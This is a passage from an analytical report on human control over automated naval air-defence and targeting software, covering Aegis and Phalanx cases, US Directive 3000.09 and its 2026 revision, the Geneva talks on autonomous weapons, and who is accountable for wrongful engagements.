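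Bode and Watts argue more broadly that such practice sets a norm. When many states use these weapons for decades, a small human role comes to seem normal without anyone having to argue for it. Their example is a 2020 statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control because they operate within tight limits, target munitions and allow a person to override them. Bode and Watts reply that an override is little help to an operator who does not know when to use it.

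The evidence for the first sense of "meaningless" is fairly strong, although response time is an imperfect measure because it describes how quickly the machine can act, and the crew may have much longer. If a warship detects a slow missile at the horizon, its crew may have about a minute to think, even if its gun could respond in six seconds. The five shootdowns also do not show how often control fails, because Bode and Watts chose them as prominent failures. Crews sometimes do exercise judgement under pressure. The captain of *Sides*, for example, watched Iran Air 655 and judged that it was no threat.

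The claim that control has declined over time has weaker support. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) describes tracking and targeting in three close-in systems from the late 1970s, including Phalanx, as "fully automatic". If they had these functions from the beginning, later upgrades had little control left to remove. Some upgrades may restore control by giving the operator separate evidence that the radar display lacks. Bode and Watts mention an infrared camera on the French Crotale that, according to its manufacturer, lets the operator see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

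As Bode and Watts acknowledge, public sources also seldom reveal the rules of engagement. Their catalogue is therefore better evidence of what these weapons allow than of what crews do with them.

### Control exercised in advance

The main reply to Bode and Watts is that they look for control too late in the process. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, cites Aegis doctrine statements as a way for a commander to turn an intention into the ship's behaviour without making every decision personally. Boardman and McNeish add that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible because an enemy may jam communications, a missile may arrive too fast, or one person may have too many systems to watch. They also cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who considers control over design stricter than control during use, because an operator with a veto may not understand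 why the system behaves as it does.

Bode and Watts accept that limits on design and use matter, but they consider the interaction between operator and machine decisive because limits set earlier can fail. The Tornado case supports their view, since the Patriot's classification criteria were a form of control set in advance and were too broad.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposed a test, discussed by Amoroso and Tamburrini, that helps explain when control in advance works. Under this test, commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in those situations without the order. A captain who activates a doctrine statement therefore has to be confident that the coming battle will resemble the one the statement was written for. This confidence should fall as the area becomes more crowded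 and less predictable.

The hardest cases for a doctrine statement are those its writers did not foresee. Suppose a damaged friendly jet with a dead transponder is returning towards the imaginary destroyer at 230 metres a second, flying at 60 metres to stay below enemy radar. It meets every condition in the statement, although the captain would never have wanted to fire on it.

A person on watch could still help here. From an antenna 20 metres up, the radar could first detect the jet at about 50 kilometres. The jet would then take about 110 seconds to reach the 25-kilometre limit, long enough for someone to call the carrier and ask whether an aircraft is missing. The missile, travelling at 850 metres a second, would appear at about 28 kilometres and reach the limit about three seconds later. Control in advance may be the only kind possible against the missile, but it is a poor reason to remove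 a person who would have time to notice something odd about slower tracks.

Advance control also weakens as the rules age. Suppose something that matters to the doctrine statements, such as a flight route or the state of the IFF equipment, changes at random once every 48 hours on average. The chance that nothing has changed after t hours is e^(−t/48), which is 96% after two hours, 78% after twelve and 61% after a day. A navy could make statements expire unless an officer renews them, and make them require human approval again when an IFF fault appears. This would help with changes that someone has thought to monitor, but not with the damaged jet, whose own transponder failed while the ship's equipment was working.

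Amoroso and Tamburrini reject what they call "boxed autonomy", in which people set limits and the weapon chooses targets within them without supervision. They make an exception only if the limits are so tight that each targeting decision can still be traced to a person. Britain's experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that armed forces sometimes agree. An early version could only search for targets on its own, within an area the operator had set. The Royal Air Force found this incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan and had the missile modified so that people could select targets with a laser.

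A supervised Aegis ship allows more control than that, provided the crew has time to turn the firing key off.

### When a person makes the result worse

Davidovic raises a different objection. Whether a system works better with a person in the loop is a question of fact, and sometimes the answer is no. One of her examples is ship self-defence against very fast weapons. If adding a person leads to more deaths, requiring one is hard to defend on safety grounds.

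Whether it is better to require an officer's approval before firing can change from one day to the next, so a navy that always required it or never did would sometimes be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that requiring approval prevents half of all shots at misidentified friendly aircraft, but the delay lets one more missile in twenty get through. On a quiet patrol with one misidentified jet and no missiles, approval prevents half a wrongful shot on average and lets no extra missiles through. During an attack by 40 missiles with the same jet present, it still prevents half a wrongful shot on average but lets two more missiles through, each of which might hit a ship with hundreds of people aboard.

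Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that even a machine that makes fewer errors than people on average can make errors that a person would easily catch, because people and machines tend to fail in different ways. This is a good reason to keep a person in the decision when they have time and separate evidence. The argument is weak when they have neither, because they will mostly delay correct shots and approve wrong ones.

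Davidovic also argues that human oversight can be an illusion even when operators have enough time. Developers test a weapon with its operators. If the operators wrongly distrust the machine, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept its advice more often. The operators still approve every target, but the developers have designed the process to produce that approval.

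Even well-intentioned developers can choose a display that leads operators to accept every label. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time. With one display, operators accept 95% of its correct labels and reject 60% of its wrong ones, so the final answer is right 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 93.3% of the time. With another display, they accept every label, and the final answer is right 95% of the time. A developer who measures only overall accuracy will choose the second display, although its operators catch no errors. To prevent this, testers should report separately how often crews reject wrong labels, and should count a shot at an airliner as far worse than a few seconds' delay.

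Davidovic sees no moral difference between picking one target and defining a set of targets, if the information is equally good. Someone who thinks that respect for human dignity requires a person to make each decision to kill will disagree, whatever the error rates. But much of the practical dispute depends on whether the information is equally good. When a sea-skimming missile approaches at 850 metres a second, a description written months earlier may identify it as well as an officer could in 13 seconds. With an aircraft approaching at 230 metres a second, the officer has more time and may learn something that no description written in advance could have included.

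### Why decision support raises the same question

Many of the AI functions planned for combat management systems only inform or recommend, so a person formally makes every decision. Bode argues that this does not settle the question of control, because the software affects how people understand the situation and which actions they consider. She defines human agency as the capacity to understand the context, deliberate and act on the decision in a way that ensures responsibility. Decision support can weaken each part of this capacity, even if the weapon is entirely manual.

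Suppose a CMS is following 40 tracks and highlights the five it ranks as most dangerous. The officer examines those five carefully and rejects one of the recommendations. The software's selection has in effect determined that nobody will examine the other 35, even though the officer's review looks like good human control. If one of the 35 is a missile that the classifier mislabeled as a patrol aircraft, the officer never approved or rejected anything about it. An assistant that omits the option to wait similarly denies the officer the first NATO dimension, freedom to choose among the possible courses of action.

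Besides automation bias, Bode warns of action bias, which makes people prefer doing something to doing nothing. A recommendation to fire could trigger both. Faster software may also leave less time for thought, because commanders come to expect decisions as quickly as recommendations arrive. Her evidence on decision support comes mainly from press and research accounts of a few systems used by the United States and in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. She considers them representative, which is hard to verify, and none of them is a ship's CMS. The experiments described earlier are better evidence that automation bias could occur on a ship.

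The six questions therefore apply to a recommendation as much as to an automatic launch. A navy would have to ask whether the officer knows how the software chose the highlighted tracks, has time to look at any others and can see evidence that the ranking did not use. It could also display a few random tracks from outside the top five and record how often the crew disagrees with how the software ranked them. This would take attention away from the most urgent tracks, so it suits a quiet watch better than an attack.

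Bode's most useful recommendation is to state what each person is there to do. People might be there to correct the machine's errors, stop it in an emergency, slow a decision, protect human dignity or answer for the result. An officer who has to catch wrong labels needs separate evidence and time to compare it with the labels. One who only has to stop a malfunctioning weapon needs a fast switch and a clear sign of the malfunction, but may not need to understand the classifier. The person who answers for the result needs authority over the rules and accurate information about the equipment, perhaps weeks before the engagement. Many designs leave all of these jobs to whoever is at the console when the missile appears, although nobody can do them all in 13 seconds.

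## What law and government policy require

No treaty in force mentions meaningful human control. The law of armed conflict instead imposes duties on people and states when they attack, whatever software they use. A combat management system has no legal duties, and no court can punish it. If it labels an airliner hostile and the ship fires, the legal questions concern what the crew, their commanders and their government did to avoid that.

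### The duties of a ship under attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined it but accepts several of its rules as custom that binds every state. Three duties apply to each attack:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
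- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

A ship that shoots down a missile is also attacking in the legal sense, because the protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. The protocol's detailed rules mainly protect civilians on land, and for operations at sea and in the air it requires "all reasonable precautions". The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, is more specific but is not a treaty. Under the manual, a crew that is unsure whether an airliner is helping the enemy's military action must presume that it is not. This helps when the crew knows that the aircraft is an airliner, but it doesn't settle what to do with a track that could be either an airliner or a missile.

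The requirements of the duty of precaution depend mostly on how much time there is. If an officer has a minute or more to check the track against other evidence but doesn't, and the ship shoots down an airliner, it is hard to argue that the crew did everything feasible. An officer with 13 seconds can do very little, but the duty also covers the people who planned the attack. The board that writes a ship's doctrine statements has months to compare them with airline routes, so it may fail in this duty even if the officer on watch does not.

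The law gives no figure for how sure the officer must be. In the earlier example with faulty IFF equipment, a silent aircraft had a 33% chance of being friendly. If it had the same chance of being an airliner, few lawyers would defend firing at once when there was time to check. The case is less clear at 2%, particularly if waiting could lead to the loss of the ship. A classifier's confidence score can inform this judgement, but someone still has to decide how much certainty is enough.

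Proportionality matters more near shipping than over an empty sea, where there are no civilians to harm. Shells that miss a missile may hit a tanker behind it, and an interceptor that loses its target may find another aircraft, as one account says happened to the Hornet in 2003. The crew has to weigh this risk against the advantage of saving a ship with perhaps 300 people aboard. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written for a British parliamentary inquiry, argues that software cannot make such comparisons because no common scale measures a human life against a military objective. The weapon-assignment formula could include a penalty for hitting a tanker, but whoever set the penalty would be making the comparison.

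These rules do not protect a navy's own aircrew. When *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet, the crew did not violate the rule of distinction, and the captain answered to the US Navy under its own rules. Outside armed conflict, a ship may still defend itself, but the Chicago Convention on civil aviation forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The convention does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including the right of self-defence.

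### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a procedure for this review or require states to publish the result. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policies.

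It is uncertain whether a classifier that only labels tracks counts as a weapon or a means of warfare. Since it fires nothing, lawyers could leave it out and review only the missile and launcher. But it makes more sense to review the weapon together with the software that chooses or suggests its targets, because if the crew usually fires at what the classifier marks as a missile, the classifier is the part most likely to direct the weapon at an airliner.

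Software updates raise a similar problem. A lawyer may have approved a classifier because it rarely mistook airliners for missiles, and retraining could change that error rate without changing anything the crew can see. A navy that updates its software every six months needs a rule for deciding which updates require a new review. The rule should at least cover any update that raises the error rate for civil aircraft above an agreed limit.

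### Directive 3000.09

The most detailed American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive applies to the department and its forces but is not a statute, so the department can rewrite it.

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Systems that a person supervises and can override also count. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group, but a type of aircraft is not. By these definitions, a captain who activates a doctrine statement has described a type of target but has not selected an individual target or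 specific group. An Aegis ship in Auto-Special is therefore using an autonomous weapon system, even if the crew wrote its rules carefully.

Designers of both kinds of system must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not say what level is appropriate, and Watts calls the standard ambiguous and possibly elastic. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so a captain can exercise that judgment earlier, when approving the rules. This flexibility is useful because engagements differ so much, but it gives designers little guidance on how many seconds or what evidence an officer needs.

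The requirements for displays are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, and they must get "transparent feedback on system status". A console that did not show repeated IFF failures would not meet this requirement.

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system before formal development, and a slightly different group must approve it before fielding. Among other things, they check the test plans or results, the risk to anything that is not a target, and the legal review. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals if there is an urgent military need.

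Most automatic ship defence does not need the senior review, because the directive exempts operator-supervised systems that engage "materiel targets" to stop time-critical or saturation attacks on a crewed ship or base. The table shows how the directive would probably apply to different functions.

| Function | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier labels tracks and an officer selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
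| Software ranks threats and recommends weapons, and an officer selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Auto-Special or Phalanx fires automatically at missiles attacking the ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, exempt as local defence |
| A ship's missiles automatically select and attack enemy vessels far away | Autonomous | Yes |
| An assistant searches maintenance records | Not a weapon system | No, outside the directive |

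The directive covers some decision-support software. Its semi-autonomous category expressly includes weapon systems that use autonomy to track and identify targets, point them out to an operator, rank them or time the shot, as long as the operator selects the targets. The directive's rules on testing, displays and training apply to these systems, but not to software that isn't part of a weapon system, such as a headquarters assistant that summarises reports. It is unclear whether the rules apply to an assistant that can change a track's label in the combat management system. A navy should treat such an assistant as part of the weapon system, because a weapon may fire on the basis of that label.

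### Gaps in the exemption

The exemption for ship defence has a good rationale, but some of its conditions are weaker than they look. Navies have used automatic modes against missiles for decades, and a ship under a saturation attack may not survive without them. The exempt systems still need testing and a legal review, and department guidance must require officials to document why the exemption applies.

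Supervision requires that the operator be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a missile is about a mile away and the gun has five seconds to hit it, a supervisor could hardly recognise a wrong target and stop the burst in time. A system may therefore have been designed for supervision that its crew cannot provide in practice.

The directive takes the exemption's term "materiel" from the Pentagon's dictionary, where it means military equipment in general, which would include crewed fighters as well as missiles and drones. On that reading, a ship could fire automatically, without the senior review, at a crewed enemy aircraft that was taking part in an attack on it.

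The most important gap concerns learned models. Suppose the US Navy replaced the rules that identify tracks for Auto-Special with a learned classifier. A substantial change to the algorithms of an autonomous weapon that has passed the senior review can require a new review. But an exempt system stays exempt as long as the Navy intends to use it only for local defence, so no senior official outside the ordinary approval process would have to examine the new classifier. Testers would have to check that critical safety features had not deteriorated, partly at the direction of DOT&E, which has lost many of its staff. The exemption is much harder to justify for a learned classifier, because nobody can read it as a crew can read the rules.

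Little is public about how strictly the Pentagon applies the senior review to other weapons. In March 2019, a spokesperson said no weapon had been required to undergo it. In August 2023, an official said the process had started but the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### The dispute over the revision

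President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision of the January 2023 text.

US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, asking how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that significantly weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. The Patriot and *Gettysburg* cases show that friendly fire is a serious concern for a ship's crew.

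The order came after the Pentagon took action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the company had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Some members of Congress want to write limits into law, which the Pentagon could not change as easily as a directive. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

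The scope of the directive is also disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, although the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs the weapons increasingly makes the decisions. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands a munition.

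This would change little for Aegis, because the directive already classifies a system by what it can do. It could matter more for separate software that directs weapons on several ships at once. CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which is much broader than CSIS's own definition. The broader wording would cover a program that only ranks threats, because its ranking can lead to a kill even though the program cannot engage anything itself. The Pentagon would have to choose between the definition and the broader wording, and only the broader wording would bring all decision support into the autonomous category.

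*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for tightening the existing definitions rather than overhauling them, because people confuse the terms. This seems the better approach for a CMS, since the semi-autonomous category already includes the functions that worry critics of decision support. The main problem is that systems in this category never require a senior review, even when an officer has only seconds to check what the software recommends. The Pentagon could require a review based on how much checking the crew can do, without changing the definition of "autonomous".

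### British and Chinese policy

Under a 2022 policy quoted by Watts, Britain opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". "Involvement" is a looser term than "control". Because the policy covers the whole lifecycle, people can also be involved by designing the system or writing its rules, without approving each shot.

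Britain has also said that it does not operate or plan to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Enemark thinks this assurance relied on a very narrow definition, under which an autonomous system understands "higher-level intent" and chooses a course of action without depending on human oversight. No gun on a warship meets that definition, but Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx, which counts as autonomous under the American definition when it is in automatic mode. The two countries could therefore classify the same gun differently, with Britain calling it automated rather than autonomous. The ministry has since withdrawn the publication that contained the narrow definition. Watts and Enemark both urged Britain to move closer to the American definition.

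Enemark's test of meaningful control is stricter than British policy on one point. He considers a crew's control less meaningful if they can hand over target selection by flicking a switch, because they can so easily give in to the temptation. This applies to any ship with an automatic mode. But the switch also lets a crew keep manual control on a quiet patrol and use automatic fire only during an attack. Without it, they would have to use the same mode in both situations.

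China's position is narrower still. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, have indiscriminate effects and can develop beyond what people expect. Auto-Special lacks at least one of these, because a crew can turn it off. A ban limited to weapons with all five would not affect any of the automatic air defence modes described earlier, and would mostly cover weapons that existing law already forbids for being indiscriminate.

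### The talks in Geneva

Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so even one country can block a proposal that most others support.

By 2025, the experts were working on a draft known as the rolling text. It described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. It called for human judgement and control suited to the context, with measures such as limits on the targets, duration and area of an operation. The description does not distinguish between attack and defence, so it would seem to include Phalanx in automatic mode. The proposed limits would not necessarily ban Phalanx, which has a short range and fires at a narrow class of targets. They might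 restrict Auto-Special more, since its missiles reach much farther and its targets depend on what the crew enters.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed negotiations on a "draft protocol" by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. A protocol to the convention would be a binding treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries had proposed a faster schedule, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, and Løvold cites the vote as evidence of broad support for controls.

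On 21 November, the UN arms conference gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international "instrument" on autonomous weapons. It did not give them a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which the United States, Russia and other major military powers had opposed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members postponed the decision on whether the instrument will be binding until the drafting is finished.

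The positions were far apart:

- The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty.
- Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and raised procedural objections. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. They and most other participating governments maintained that nobody had designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting.
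- The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

JURIST reports that the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The coalition criticised the result as a diluted mandate. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward and pointed out that the need for consensus had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts can now draft rules instead of only discussing them, but the states that opposed a treaty in November can still block one in 2028.

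Russia is right that the rules on distinction and precautions already apply to automatic weapons. But those rules do not specify how long a ship may leave an automatic mode on, what the crew must be able to see or how thoroughly the classifier must have been tested. New rules could, but they would also have to work in the places where ships most need automatic defence. Since 2021, the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and limiting the rest. It suggests, for example, allowing their use only where no civilians are present. Applied strictly, this limit would prevent a destroyer from using Auto-Special while escorting tankers through the Red Sea, even if a missile would otherwise hit a tanker. The narrower exception suggested earlier, for tracks whose speed and height rule out a crewed aircraft, would suit ships better.

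### Who answers for a wrongful engagement

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, and it must pay compensation if it breaks the protocol's rules. This doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. But lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the rules when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake, and it can be hard to bring a state before a court. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled the case in 1996, and the United States paid the victims' families without admitting liability.

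People who fire on civilians by mistake are hard to convict of war crimes, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who honestly believes that an airliner is a missile does not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief is careless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower threshold, accepting recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians. National law can go further. After a Tor-M1 battery shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison and gave the battery's commander the longest term.

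Commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to act. If the officer on watch made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. A navy can still discipline a commander for negligence without showing intent, but outcomes vary. The captain of *Gettysburg* left the ship, while Central Command took no action against the director whose order led to the Hornet's loss in 2003.

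Designers and manufacturers are even less likely to face a court. Families of passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars such claims against the government over combat activities. The court extended the same protection to the companies. A company that supplied a faulty classifier could make the same argument.

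The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would create a responsibility gap, because the programmer cannot foresee everything the machine will do, the commander does not control its choice of target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. He concluded that it is wrong to use such a weapon in war if nobody can fairly be blamed for the deaths it causes. Human Rights Watch has also warned about gaps in accountability.

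The main reply is that people still make choices that they can be asked to justify. Someone selected the training data, accepted the error rate, wrote the doctrine statement and turned on the automatic mode. An official who approves a classifier knowing that it often mistakes airliners for missiles is responsible for that decision, even without seeing the track. The gap is also older than AI. Nobody went to prison for the *Vincennes* shootdown, although people made the decision and the computer had recorded the correct data.

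The evidence from air defence supports the reply on moral responsibility, but is less reassuring about the law. Criminal law already has trouble holding individuals responsible when several people make honest mistakes, and a learned model can make this worse. Investigators could trace the Tornado's wrong classification to criteria that were too broad, and could ask who had written them. If a learned classifier makes the same mistake, they may find no single choice that caused it, only a series of decisions about data, testing and updates that each seemed reasonable.

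Enemark argues that an operator who could not understand the system or intervene would be a scapegoat if blamed for the error, and that its real source would "remain unknown and unaddressed". A navy can reduce this risk by naming, before a deployment, who is responsible for the classifier's error rate, the doctrine statements and the state of the IFF equipment. Each would need the authority to switch the function off or restrict it. If *Gettysburg* had had such an officer for its IFF equipment, investigators could have asked why that officer let the cruiser keep relying on it after eleven failures a day.
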